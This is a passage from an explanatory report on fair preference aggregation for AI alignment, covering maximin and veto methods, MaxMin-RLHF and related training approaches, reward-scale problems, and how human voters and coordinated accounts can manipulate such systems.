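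The veto protects a tiny group from unusual statements that target it. Suppose a language model writes a neutral statement 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. A minority of more than 1% can block the insult, because its members prefer the neutral statements that make up the other 99% of the alternatives. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups, uses a majority rule called the Schulze method. Chooi and colleagues point out that this method would select the insult if a slight majority preferred it.

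Limited vetoes also make hateful groups less of a problem. If 5% of participants are racists, they can block only about the 5% of statements they like least. If 10% of the statements support racial equality, the racists can't block them all, whereas under maximin agreement they could.

However, the power of a veto depends on the pool of alternatives. Someone who filled half the pool with extreme statements could use up other people's vetoes. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking participants at random and having a model write a statement from each participant's point of view.

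Their algorithm draws a sample of statements from the pool, then repeatedly picks a random participant to remove their least favorite remaining statement until one is left. With infinitely many alternatives, there may be no statement that nobody can block, so the method allows a tolerance ε and lets a coalition block a statement only if it prefers more than 1 − s + ε of the alternatives. The sample size depends on ε rather than on the number of participants. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 10,800 statements, far too many for a person to read, but smaller samples did well in practice.

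The researchers tested the approach on six topics, with 100 fictional voters and 100 statements per topic. GPT-5 mini wrote the statements and ranked them on the voters' behalf. Each voting rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition among all 100 voters could block the winner, so a score of 0 is ideal.

On abortion, a method that uses vetoes averaged 0.0008 and the Schulze method 0.0108. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, scored 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random. The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement, and repeated the test with conservative voters only:

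| Method (topic: abortion) | All voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model given 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings of them | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model found common ground for the mixed population fairly well, but for conservatives it did better than a random statement only when it was given descriptions of the voters. The gap depended on the topic. On healthcare, the model given only the topic scored 0.005 with conservative voters, compared with 0.043 for a random statement. The abortion result is still a reason not to let a model fill the gaps in a value specification with its own version of a compromise.

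The veto method's low scores are unsurprising, because it is designed to find statements that coalitions can't block. The comparison did not include maximin agreement, and all the voters were simulated.

### Writing a compromise that suits the least satisfied person

If A, B and C are all disappointing, the organiser can look for a better statement. Blair and Larson's second method does this by applying maximin as a language model writes. They represent each participant by a model given that participant's opinion, and measure the probability that model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a statement gives the participant's score for it. The method then searches for the statement with the highest minimum score.

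In their illustration, one person favours solar power and another nuclear power:

| Statement | Solar supporter (%) | Nuclear supporter (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in a diverse mix of clean energy | 56 | 63 | 56 |
| Choose nuclear power | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Invest in clean energy, mainly solar | 49 | 14 | 14 |
| Wait before deciding | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The method selects the diverse mix. It can't check every possible longer text. One version, beam search, keeps the four most promising unfinished statements at each step. Another looks four steps ahead before choosing the next word. Looking ahead matters because a search that considers only the next word may avoid anything controversial, even if a later qualification would have made it acceptable.

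Blair and Larson compared the methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured how surprising each finished statement was to the model of the participant it suited worst, using a score called perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Method | Average score for the worst-suited participant |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four steps ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
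| Habermas Machine's procedure with the same model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

Beam search optimised the same measure used to judge it, which gave it an advantage. A different language model wrote the original Habermas Machine statements, so they may have received low probabilities for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion. In a separate check with 42 people, the probabilities correlated only weakly with people's own ratings of statements, although the correlation rose when the model received more of each person's opinion. The method also protects individuals rather than groups, so a single participant whose opinion the model misinterprets could determine the wording. Blair and Larson recommend that, for now, participants treat its statements as material for discussion rather than binding decisions.

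## Training a model on the lowest group's reward

A developer can also apply maximin without written principles. It collects people's choices between pairs of answers, works out how well the model currently serves each group, and trains the model to do better for the worst-off group.

### How a single reward can hide a minority

Ordinary training from comparisons starts with a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly assume that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

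probability that y₁ beats y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The software searches for the scores that make the choices people made most likely. The developer then tunes the language model to maximize its answers' scores minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

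Suppose that 80% of the comparisons come from people who choose a detailed answer over a brief one 90% of the time, and 20% come from people who choose the brief one 90% of the time. The detailed answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the pooled comparisons, and the minority's consistent preference looks the same as random noise in the majority's choices. A single reward model trained on this data scores the detailed answer about one point higher, and the language model learns to write detailed answers for everyone.

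*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, who wanted concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of the raters' choices correctly, while separate models for each group predicted 67.9%. Separate models also narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence about minorities, because the groups were the same size and the pooled model did worse than chance.

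### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave each group its own reward model and trained one language model for all of them. Their objective is:

maximise over π: [the minimum over groups u of E(r_u(x, y))] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the language model, and E(r_u(x, y)) is the average reward its answers get from group u across all prompts. KL(π, π_ref) measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

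If nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, the method has to learn the groups and their rewards together:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a rough reward model for each.
2. The software assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it, then repeats the assignment until the groups settle.

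This method resembles how Polis forms opinion clusters, except that it uses choices between answers. It needs several comparisons from each rater because one choice gives little evidence of the rater's group.

The training software then repeatedly calculates each group's average reward under the current language model and adjusts the model slightly to raise the lowest one, subject to the penalty. If people who like brief answers are worst off, the answers get shorter until another group becomes worst off, and the next adjustment favours that group.

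### What the 2024 experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first proved what they call an impossibility result. It sets a lower limit on how much worse a group does under a model trained on one pooled reward than under a model trained for that group alone. The limit is proportional to ε × (1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10%, 1 − η rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

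The theorem's name overstates its result. No single model, including one trained by maximin, can be ideal for groups that want different things. The theorem is still useful because it shows that pooling puts more of the loss on small and unusual groups. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives a stronger negative result, showing that for some populations, every method of learning from pairwise comparisons can be arbitrarily bad at finding even the average reward.

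In a first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were fairly easy to reconcile because a short review can also be positive.

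A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models for three pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose their answers over the starting model's:

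| Training method | Pair 1 (%) | Pair 2 (%) | Pair 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The second figure in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the ten-to-one runs. MaxMin-RLHF's lower win rate in each pair is 9 to 12 points above that of the ten-to-one model. However, its reward models seem to have been trained on data from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the middle row is a fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over it is only about one to six points. With 50 test prompts, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

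### When the worst-off group is also small

The equal numbers matter because the accuracy of a group's reward model depends on the group's data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority badly when the minority supplied few of the comparisons. The method targeted the right group but had a poor estimate of what that group wanted.

Their remedy is to train part of the reward model on everyone's data. This shared layer identifies a limited number of traits, such as correctness or brevity, and each group's reward is a different weighting of those traits. A small group then needs only enough data to estimate its weights.

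They tested both methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, again with simulated groups. In the second test, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted solutions that reasoned step by step. The minority's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared traits | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: shared traits |
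|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Neither method came close to a model trained on the groups' true rewards, which scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than the new method once the minority supplied 15% of the data, probably because it could then learn details that the shared traits missed. The tests also favored the new method because Mukherjee and colleagues built a common preference into each pair of groups. The method would give less benefit to minorities that have little in common with the majority, which are the ones that most need the protection.

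### Guarantees for several parties

Zhong and colleagues prove how close a model can get to the best possible one when several parties have each supplied a limited number of comparisons, assuming that the parties' rewards share a few underlying traits. Their method scores each candidate model under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data and chooses the one with the highest score. Ranking statements by a lower confidence bound is cautious in the same way.

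With high probability, the shortfall is at most a constant times:

C × √((r² + d × r² × log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features that describe an answer, r is the number of shared traits, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C is larger when the comparisons include few answers like those the best model would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per party halves the limit. Adding parties shrinks the middle term, because they all contribute to learning the shared traits.

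The same limit applies whether the developer maximises the average, the Nash welfare or the minimum. The proof already requires an accurate estimate for every party, so concentrating on the worst-off one adds nothing to the limit, even though the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If the parties supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest of those numbers, so one party with little data weakens the guarantee for all.

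Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. Pooling the comparisons left a large shortfall that extra data did not remove, even when every party had equal weight. Their method, which maximised Nash welfare, also did better than pooling when they judged the results by the minimum.

The guarantees depend on knowing which party made each choice, on honest answers, and on rewards that follow the assumed form. They also assume that a reward of 3 means the same thing for every party.

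### Lowest on which scale?

Comparisons alone can't show how well off a group is, because they don't set a zero point for its rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that even adding a different constant for each prompt makes no difference.

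The unit of reward is hardly better. If 95% of one group and 73% of another prefer the same answer, its reward lead is about three points in the first group and one point in the second. The larger lead means the first group chooses more consistently, but the members of the second may care more.

Suppose a developer has to choose between three models that are equally far from the starting model, so the penalty makes no difference. The groups' average rewards are:

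| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Detailed | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Maximin selects Medium. But the choice changes if the developer puts group 2's rewards on a different scale:

| Change to group 2's rewards | Brief: lowest | Medium: lowest | Detailed: lowest | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | Medium |
| Halve each | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Detailed |
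| Double each | 6 | 5 | 3 | Brief |
| Subtract 2 from each | 1 | 2 | 3 | Detailed |
| Add 3 to each | 6 | 5 | 3 | Brief |

Group 2 prefers Detailed to Medium and Medium to Brief in every row. Shrinking its rewards makes it look worse off, so it receives priority and gets its favourite model. Raters might learn to exploit this. Comparison data could not show that the last two rows are wrong, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change any predicted choice.

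The problem also limits one of the theorems in *SharedRep-RLHF*. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how much data is enough to find the worst-off group, which they identify as the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change its ideal model, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The theorem can therefore hold only if something else has already put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

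Other rules have related problems. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's rewards can change which model has the highest total, even though that person's favourite stays the same. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages people's priorities for allocating donor hearts, after scaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. The weights could instead be scaled so that they add up to 1 themselves. If one person cares about a single criterion and another cares equally about that one and a second, the average favours the first criterion by 2.4 to 1 when the squares add up to 1, and by 3 to 1 when the weights do.

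One remedy is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst available outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In the example, Medium then wins again, with a lowest reward of 0.2. But the result depends on how bad the worst option is. Adding a fourth model with a reward of −12 in group 2 and 3 in group 1 changes group 2's rewards for the original three models to 0.75, 0.80 and 1, and Brief wins.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer ranks, so they judge a policy by the share of all possible policies that a person likes less. Changing the zero point or unit of the person's reward scale doesn't change this share. A rule based on these shares, called quantile fairness, did especially well in their tests. Calculating the shares for a large language model would be much harder than for the small decision problems they studied.

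A more practical option is to compare groups by win rates, which measure how often each group prefers the new model's answers to the starting model's. A win rate of 55% is the same fraction of choices in every group, so win rates have a common zero and unit, as agreement rates do. But they don't show how much better the answers are, and they depend on the starting model. If the starting model already suits a group perfectly, that group will have a low win rate, and maximin would then give it priority even though it needs little improvement.

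### Judging each group against its own best

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) compare each group's average benefit with what it would get from the best lottery over answers for that group alone, without looking for the worst-off group. A group's distortion is the benefit from its own best lottery divided by its average benefit. A distortion of 1 means that the group does as well as it would with that lottery.

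The GLHF method can give different answers to different users, because a chatbot often has some information about each one. The software keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. Groups can overlap, so a young doctor gets a mixture of the lotteries for young people and for doctors. After the doctor compares two answers, the software updates both groups. It therefore doesn't need a separate model for every combination of groups, and one comparison per user is enough.

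With enough data, every group's distortion is at most:

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

In this formula, β measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more, with benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4, so every group gets at least 48% of the benefit of its best lottery when β is 4. Noisier choices allow a better guarantee because people make more mistakes when two answers are almost equally good, so the mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

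Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and expertise. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when learning one lottery for everybody. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the harm that the single learned lottery did to some groups. In a second test, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while role-playing as people of different ages and backgrounds. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for the single lottery and 1.74 for random choice.

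The groupwise standard differs from maximin most clearly when one group is hard to please. Suppose group 1 could get a benefit of up to 0.9, while group 2 dislikes chatbots and could get at most 0.3, even from its own best lottery. A model that gives both groups 0.3 satisfies plain maximin. The groupwise standard requires close to 0.9 for group 1 and close to 0.3 for group 2. Doubling all of a group's benefits doesn't change the ratio, but the benefit scale still needs a meaningful zero.

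Brodkey and colleagues contrast their method with two others. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) also tells the model which group it is answering, but it minimises the training error of the group with the largest error. A group with a smaller error could still be far from its own best result. Latham and Moharrami's method (2026) maximises the benefit to the whole population, subject to a minimum for each protected group. This is close to the guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose.

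Giving different groups different answers works well for length or technical detail, but it would not settle whether a model should help someone make a weapon, because a rule against helping has to apply to everybody.

### Principles or rewards?

The strongest argument for using rewards is that no document can cover everything. Halpern and colleagues point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour much more easily than they can describe it. A constitution may require honesty and kindness without specifying how bluntly a model should tell someone that their novel is dull. People in each group could show what they think of particular replies by comparing them. These comparisons could also help with conflicts between principles, which the public constitution left the model to resolve.

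But a reward model is a large collection of numbers, which nobody can read as a set of rules. A patients' group can object to the clause on medical journals before training begins. The group would have to test many answers to discover that a reward model undervalues its members' concerns, and even then it might not find the cause. A developer could also mistake a preference for long answers for a preference for careful ones.

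Averaging rewards can also obscure a group's strong objections on one subject. The MaxMin-RLHF objective averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum. If a group's reward is 5 on the 95% of prompts about everyday matters and −5 on the 5% about religion, its average is 4.5, and the group may never count as worst off. In a vote on statements, a principle about religion would have its own lowest agreement rate across groups. The developer could get some of the same protection by calculating the minimum reward separately for each sensitive topic.

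The two approaches can also work together. Constitutional AI already turns written principles into rewards by having a model use them to choose between answers. A developer could let the public vote on the principles that limit what a model may do, then use each group's comparisons for matters the principles leave open. The experiments on MaxMin-RLHF and its successor mostly concerned length, tone and style, so there is some evidence for using rewards on such open matters but very little for using them to settle moral disputes.

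## Voting insincerely to change the outcome

Maximin agreement and its counterpart in model training both treat people's answers as sincere, so participants who understand the rule can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving answers they don't believe. This is easiest for members of the group that agrees least, because that group's votes determine the score.

### How two votes can change the winner

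Suppose 950 people in a large group and 50 in a small one vote on two statements, and only one of the statements will go into the document:

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 760 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 790 |
| Y | 798 (84%) | 31 (62%) | 829 |

Maximin selects Y because its lowest agreement rate is 62% and X's is 60%. Suppose two members of the small group agree with both statements but prefer X. If they vote against Y, its support in the small group falls to 29 out of 50, or 58%. X then wins because of two people in a thousand, even though Y had more support in both groups.

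Under overall support, 40 people would have to change their votes, because Y leads by 39. The small group has only 31 supporters of Y, so it could not change the result even if all of them lied. The table shows how many of Y's supporters would have to vote against it for X to win, if they all came from the same group:

| Rule | Small group only | Large group only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement rate | 2 | 229 |
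| Product of the two rates | 3 | 63 |
| Average of the two rates | 4 | 58 |
| Overall support | Impossible | 40 |

Most of the small group's power comes from the equal weight that the first three rules all give to its 50 people and the large group's 950. Using the minimum adds to that power by leaving the large group almost no way to respond, because its votes don't affect Y's score until its support for Y falls below the small group's.

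The two voters are taking a risk, however. If a third statement that they dislike has a lowest rate of 61%, their votes against Y make that statement the winner instead of X. To be sure of gaining, they need to know roughly how the other statements score and which group agrees least.

Nobody could prove that these voters had lied, since "agree" has no fixed standard and a person may reserve it for favourites. Their motive may also be reasonable, because a ballot that offers only "agree" and "disagree" gives them no honest way to say that they prefer X.

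People also give insincere answers without trying to change the outcome. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that when people can write values in their own words, many contribute political slogans, and these may show which side they are on rather than what they want. If participants vote on such slogans out of loyalty, maximin agreement will count their votes against the other side's statements as real objections.

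### Exaggerating on a scale

If participants choose a point on a scale instead, they can exaggerate. Suppose three groups say how cautious an AI should be, from 0 to 10, and their ideal points are 2, 3 and 8. A rule that minimises the largest distance from any group picks 5, the midpoint between the two extremes, so no group is more than three points from its ideal.

If the third group reports 10 instead of its true ideal of 8, the midpoint moves to 6, which is two points from that group's ideal and four from the first group's. The median of the three reports stays at 3 whether the third group reports 8 or 10, and a report below 3 would move the median further from the third group's ideal.

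The first group can retaliate by reporting 0, which brings the midpoint back to 5, but the result no longer depends on what the groups want. If the third group's ideal point were 6, honest reports would give a midpoint of 4, while exaggeration on both sides would still give 5. *The Battling Influencers Game* (2025) similarly models people who give feedback to an AI system and predicts that they will overstate their values because they expect others to cancel them out.

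### What it costs to remove the incentive

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their views. Economists have studied such rules through the problem of where to put a public building when each resident wants it nearby. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) suggests minimising the total distance residents must travel for a library, and the largest distance from any resident for a fire station. Minimising the largest distance corresponds to maximin because it protects whoever is worst off.

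Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate mechanism design without money*, worked out how closely a strategyproof rule can approach each aim. When the aim is to minimize the largest distance on a line, the best such rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee only that nobody will be more than twice as far away as the worst-off person would be under the ideal choice. Choosing any fixed position in the order of reports, such as the lowest or the median, achieves this. The chosen point is then within the range of reports, so nobody is further from it than the two extremes are from each other. The midpoint would have left the worst-off person half that distance away.

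No such strategyproof rule can guarantee that the largest distance between any group and the result is less than twice the minimum possible. Suppose two groups report 0 and 10, and the rule picks a point p that is at least 5. (If it picks a lower point, the same argument applies with the groups' roles swapped.) Now suppose the second group's true ideal point is p. It could get exactly p by reporting 10, so a strategyproof rule must also pick p when the group honestly reports p. The first group is then a distance of p from the result, while the midpoint would have left both groups only p/2 away.

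A rule that uses chance reduces the factor to 1.5. It picks the lowest report with probability ¼, the highest with probability ¼ and the midpoint with probability ½. In the example with ideal points of 2, 3 and 8, the expected largest distance is 4.5, compared with 3 for the midpoint. The third group's expected distance is 3 whether it reports 8 or 10, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

By contrast, the median gives the smallest total distance and is strategyproof, so a rule with that aim loses nothing by being strategyproof. For an intermediate measure, the square root of the sum of the squared distances, *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) reports that the median can be worse than the ideal by a factor of 1.41. The more weight a measure gives to the worst-off, the further a strategyproof rule can fall short of the ideal. *Mechanism Design for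 Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) finds that the limit of two for the largest distance also holds when one building is already in place.

### When the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the general result behind these limits, which is that under nearly every voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Their theorem covers rules that select a single winner without using chance, when at least three options could win and people may rank them in any order. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite always wins. Gibbard also proved a version for ballots other than rankings, so the theorem covers choosing one statement from a long list by maximin agreement.

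It does not apply to the median on a scale, because everyone there is assumed to prefer points closer to their ideal. It also does not apply if participants see every statement as either acceptable or unacceptable and have no preferences within those categories. An honest vote then helps every acceptable statement as much as one vote can and gives no help to unacceptable ones, so no other vote could do better. The two voters in the example had a reason to lie only because they preferred one acceptable statement to another.

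Choices between two outcomes are also exempt, so organisers could, for example, include every statement that gets at least 60% agreement in each group. Each statement would then be either in or out, and nobody who wants it in could gain by voting against it. In Anthropic's trial, the statements competed for a limited number of places. A fixed cut-off removes that competition, but people may still have other reasons to vote insincerely. Someone might reject a weak principle on privacy, hoping the organisers would adopt a stronger one if it failed.

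People again have an incentive to vote insincerely if the organiser divides space in the document between statements, even when they see each statement only as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose group 1 accepts only statement K, group 2 accepts only L, and group 3 accepts K and M. The best division for the worst-off group gives half the space to K and half to L, so each group accepts half the document. If group 3 claims to accept only M, each statement gets a third. Group 3 then accepts two thirds of the document, while the other groups accept only one third each.

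Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, showed that people gain nothing from this kind of lie if they cannot use the things they claim to dislike. A shared sports centre could enforce this by turning people away, but a principle in a value specification applies to everyone. Under the rule that maximises the product, people can gain by lying even with such exclusions.

Aziz and colleagues also describe a fully strategyproof rule. Each group in the example would control a third of the document and give it to the statement with the most overall support among those the group accepts. K would get two thirds and L one third. Group 3 would have no reason to lie, but group 2 would accept only a third of the document, compared with half under maximin with honest voting.

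### Changing the groups

People can also manipulate the result by changing who counts as a member of each group. In the X and Y example, suppose two members of the large group falsely claim to belong to the small one, then vote for X and against Y. The small group's support becomes 32 out of 52 for X and 31 out of 52 for Y, so X wins even though none of the group's real members changed their vote. The false claim works because the small group's votes decide the result. This feature of the rule protects the minority, but it also lets outsiders work out which identity to claim.

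Opinion clusters don't depend on what people say about themselves, but a bloc can try to form a cluster by voting alike. Suppose two clusters have 450 people each, and 90% of each cluster agrees with a statement that a bloc of 50 rejects. If the software puts the bloc in one of these clusters, the statement's lowest agreement rate falls to 81% (405 of 500). If the software gives the bloc its own cluster, the lowest rate falls to zero. The bloc can't be sure of getting its own cluster, because that depends on how the software groups everyone's votes.

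Fake accounts make both methods easier. Gelauff explains that Polis by default recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can count as a new person. Organisers can require a login, but the platform is designed mainly to be easy to join. Half of the 119 conversations had 332 participants or fewer, and a few dozen coordinated accounts would be a large share of a group that size. In *What we think about Polis*, the developers of another platform, agoracitizen.network, say this weakness makes Polis unsafe to use beyond trusted communities.

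A bloc can also influence which statements other people see, because Polis shows statements more often if people have agreed with them. Among statements that divide the groups equally, one with ten agreeing votes has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreeing votes. Early passes can also make a statement appear less often. A small group that votes first could therefore keep a statement from getting enough votes for a reliable score. A software error switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

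There is little evidence that people have exploited these weaknesses. Gelauff removed only two of 271 conversations over doubts about the votes' integrity, although subtle manipulation would be hard to see in the exported data. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says there are several ways to game the platform, but that many would be trivial to detect and most organisations need not worry about them. It gives no details, to avoid helping attackers. It also points out that a large turnout from one camp is not manipulation. vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, a consultation on ride-hailing in Taiwan, told participants that it was not a head count and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. This removes much of the reward for sending more supporters into an existing cluster, but a bloc could still try to form a new one.

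AI may make fake participants much harder to recognise. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes a warning published in *Science* about groups of AI-controlled personas that adapt to their surroundings and create an illusion of agreement. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* lists detecting statistically unlikely consensus among the remedies. This remedy suits bridging methods poorly, because real agreement between hostile groups could look as suspicious as fake agreement.

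### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

The best evidence comes from Community Notes, which publishes its code and ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested whether coordinated accounts could fake agreement between opposing sides. They ran the tests on copies of real data, not on the live platform. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X.

The attack works because the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings. One person can give multiple accounts different rating histories, then use them all to support the same note. In the simulation, 100 accounts covered most of the range of real users' positions.

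The researchers then looked at recent notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median. Fewer than ten extra ratings would have lifted 7% of these notes above the threshold for publication, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach the most extreme positions. No note that the system had already scored as unhelpful could be published with so few extra ratings. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone-verified accounts.

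They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The algorithm in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, from one side of the political axis to the other, and uses the line's height at the centre as the score. If everyone who has rated the note is on one side and likes it, a "not helpful" rating from the far end of that side tilts the line and raises it at the centre. Maximin agreement does not have this flaw as long as the groups are fixed, because a vote against a statement can never raise its lowest agreement rate among the groups.

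These figures are for the core algorithm with no reaction from other users. X has other safeguards, such as checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. A note that becomes visible also attracts new ratings, which may cause it to be hidden again.

Blocking a note can be easier than promoting one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,750 people rating 20,000 notes. When about 20% of the raters worked together to reject good notes from one side, the algorithm published almost none of those notes and treated the other side's notes as before. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly from one side, as few as 5% could be enough. The filter meant to remove unreliable raters stopped working because it judged raters against verdicts that the attackers had shifted.

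The simulation may overstate the danger, since its artificial raters follow simple rules and the algorithm already failed to publish 30–40% of the good notes when everyone was honest. But maximin agreement has the same asymmetry. A campaign can block a popular statement by controlling only one group, but it needs supporters in every group that dislikes an unpopular statement to push it through.

### Honest feedback in model training

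The people who compare answers to train a model also have an incentive to vote insincerely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that they choose strategically once they understand how a developer combines their choices. Ordinary training on pooled comparisons works like a Borda count, in which a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof either. In an example adapted from the proof, one person cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for each quality, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. With honest feedback, maximin selects A, because A gives both people a reward of 0.5 and B gives the second person 0.

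Suppose the first person pretends to dislike warmth twice as much as he likes detail. His reward from A then appears to be 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so A's lowest reward is below B's, which is 0. The model learns to give answer B, and the first person's true reward rises to 0.75 because he made himself look worse off than he is.

The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which the method of Zhong and colleagues is used to maximise total reward. One person claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody really cares about, and this makes the trained model almost worthless to the group.

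Complete protection against insincere voting also limits the average reward a method can guarantee. With k people giving feedback, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average. The proof uses a relative of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only methods that follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Either kind can turn out very badly for everyone else. The 1/k limit describes the worst case, and people who mostly want the same things would lose far less.

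Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of an answer, then trains the model on the median weight for each feature. Like Zhong and colleagues' method, it assumes the least favourable weights that fit the data. The most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), apart from a slowly growing term, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person therefore roughly halves the possible gain.

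The shortfall in average reward has two parts, which are roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding people shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of people doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant. This analysis assumes that the model can vary each feature without changing the others, which is unrealistic for some features, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

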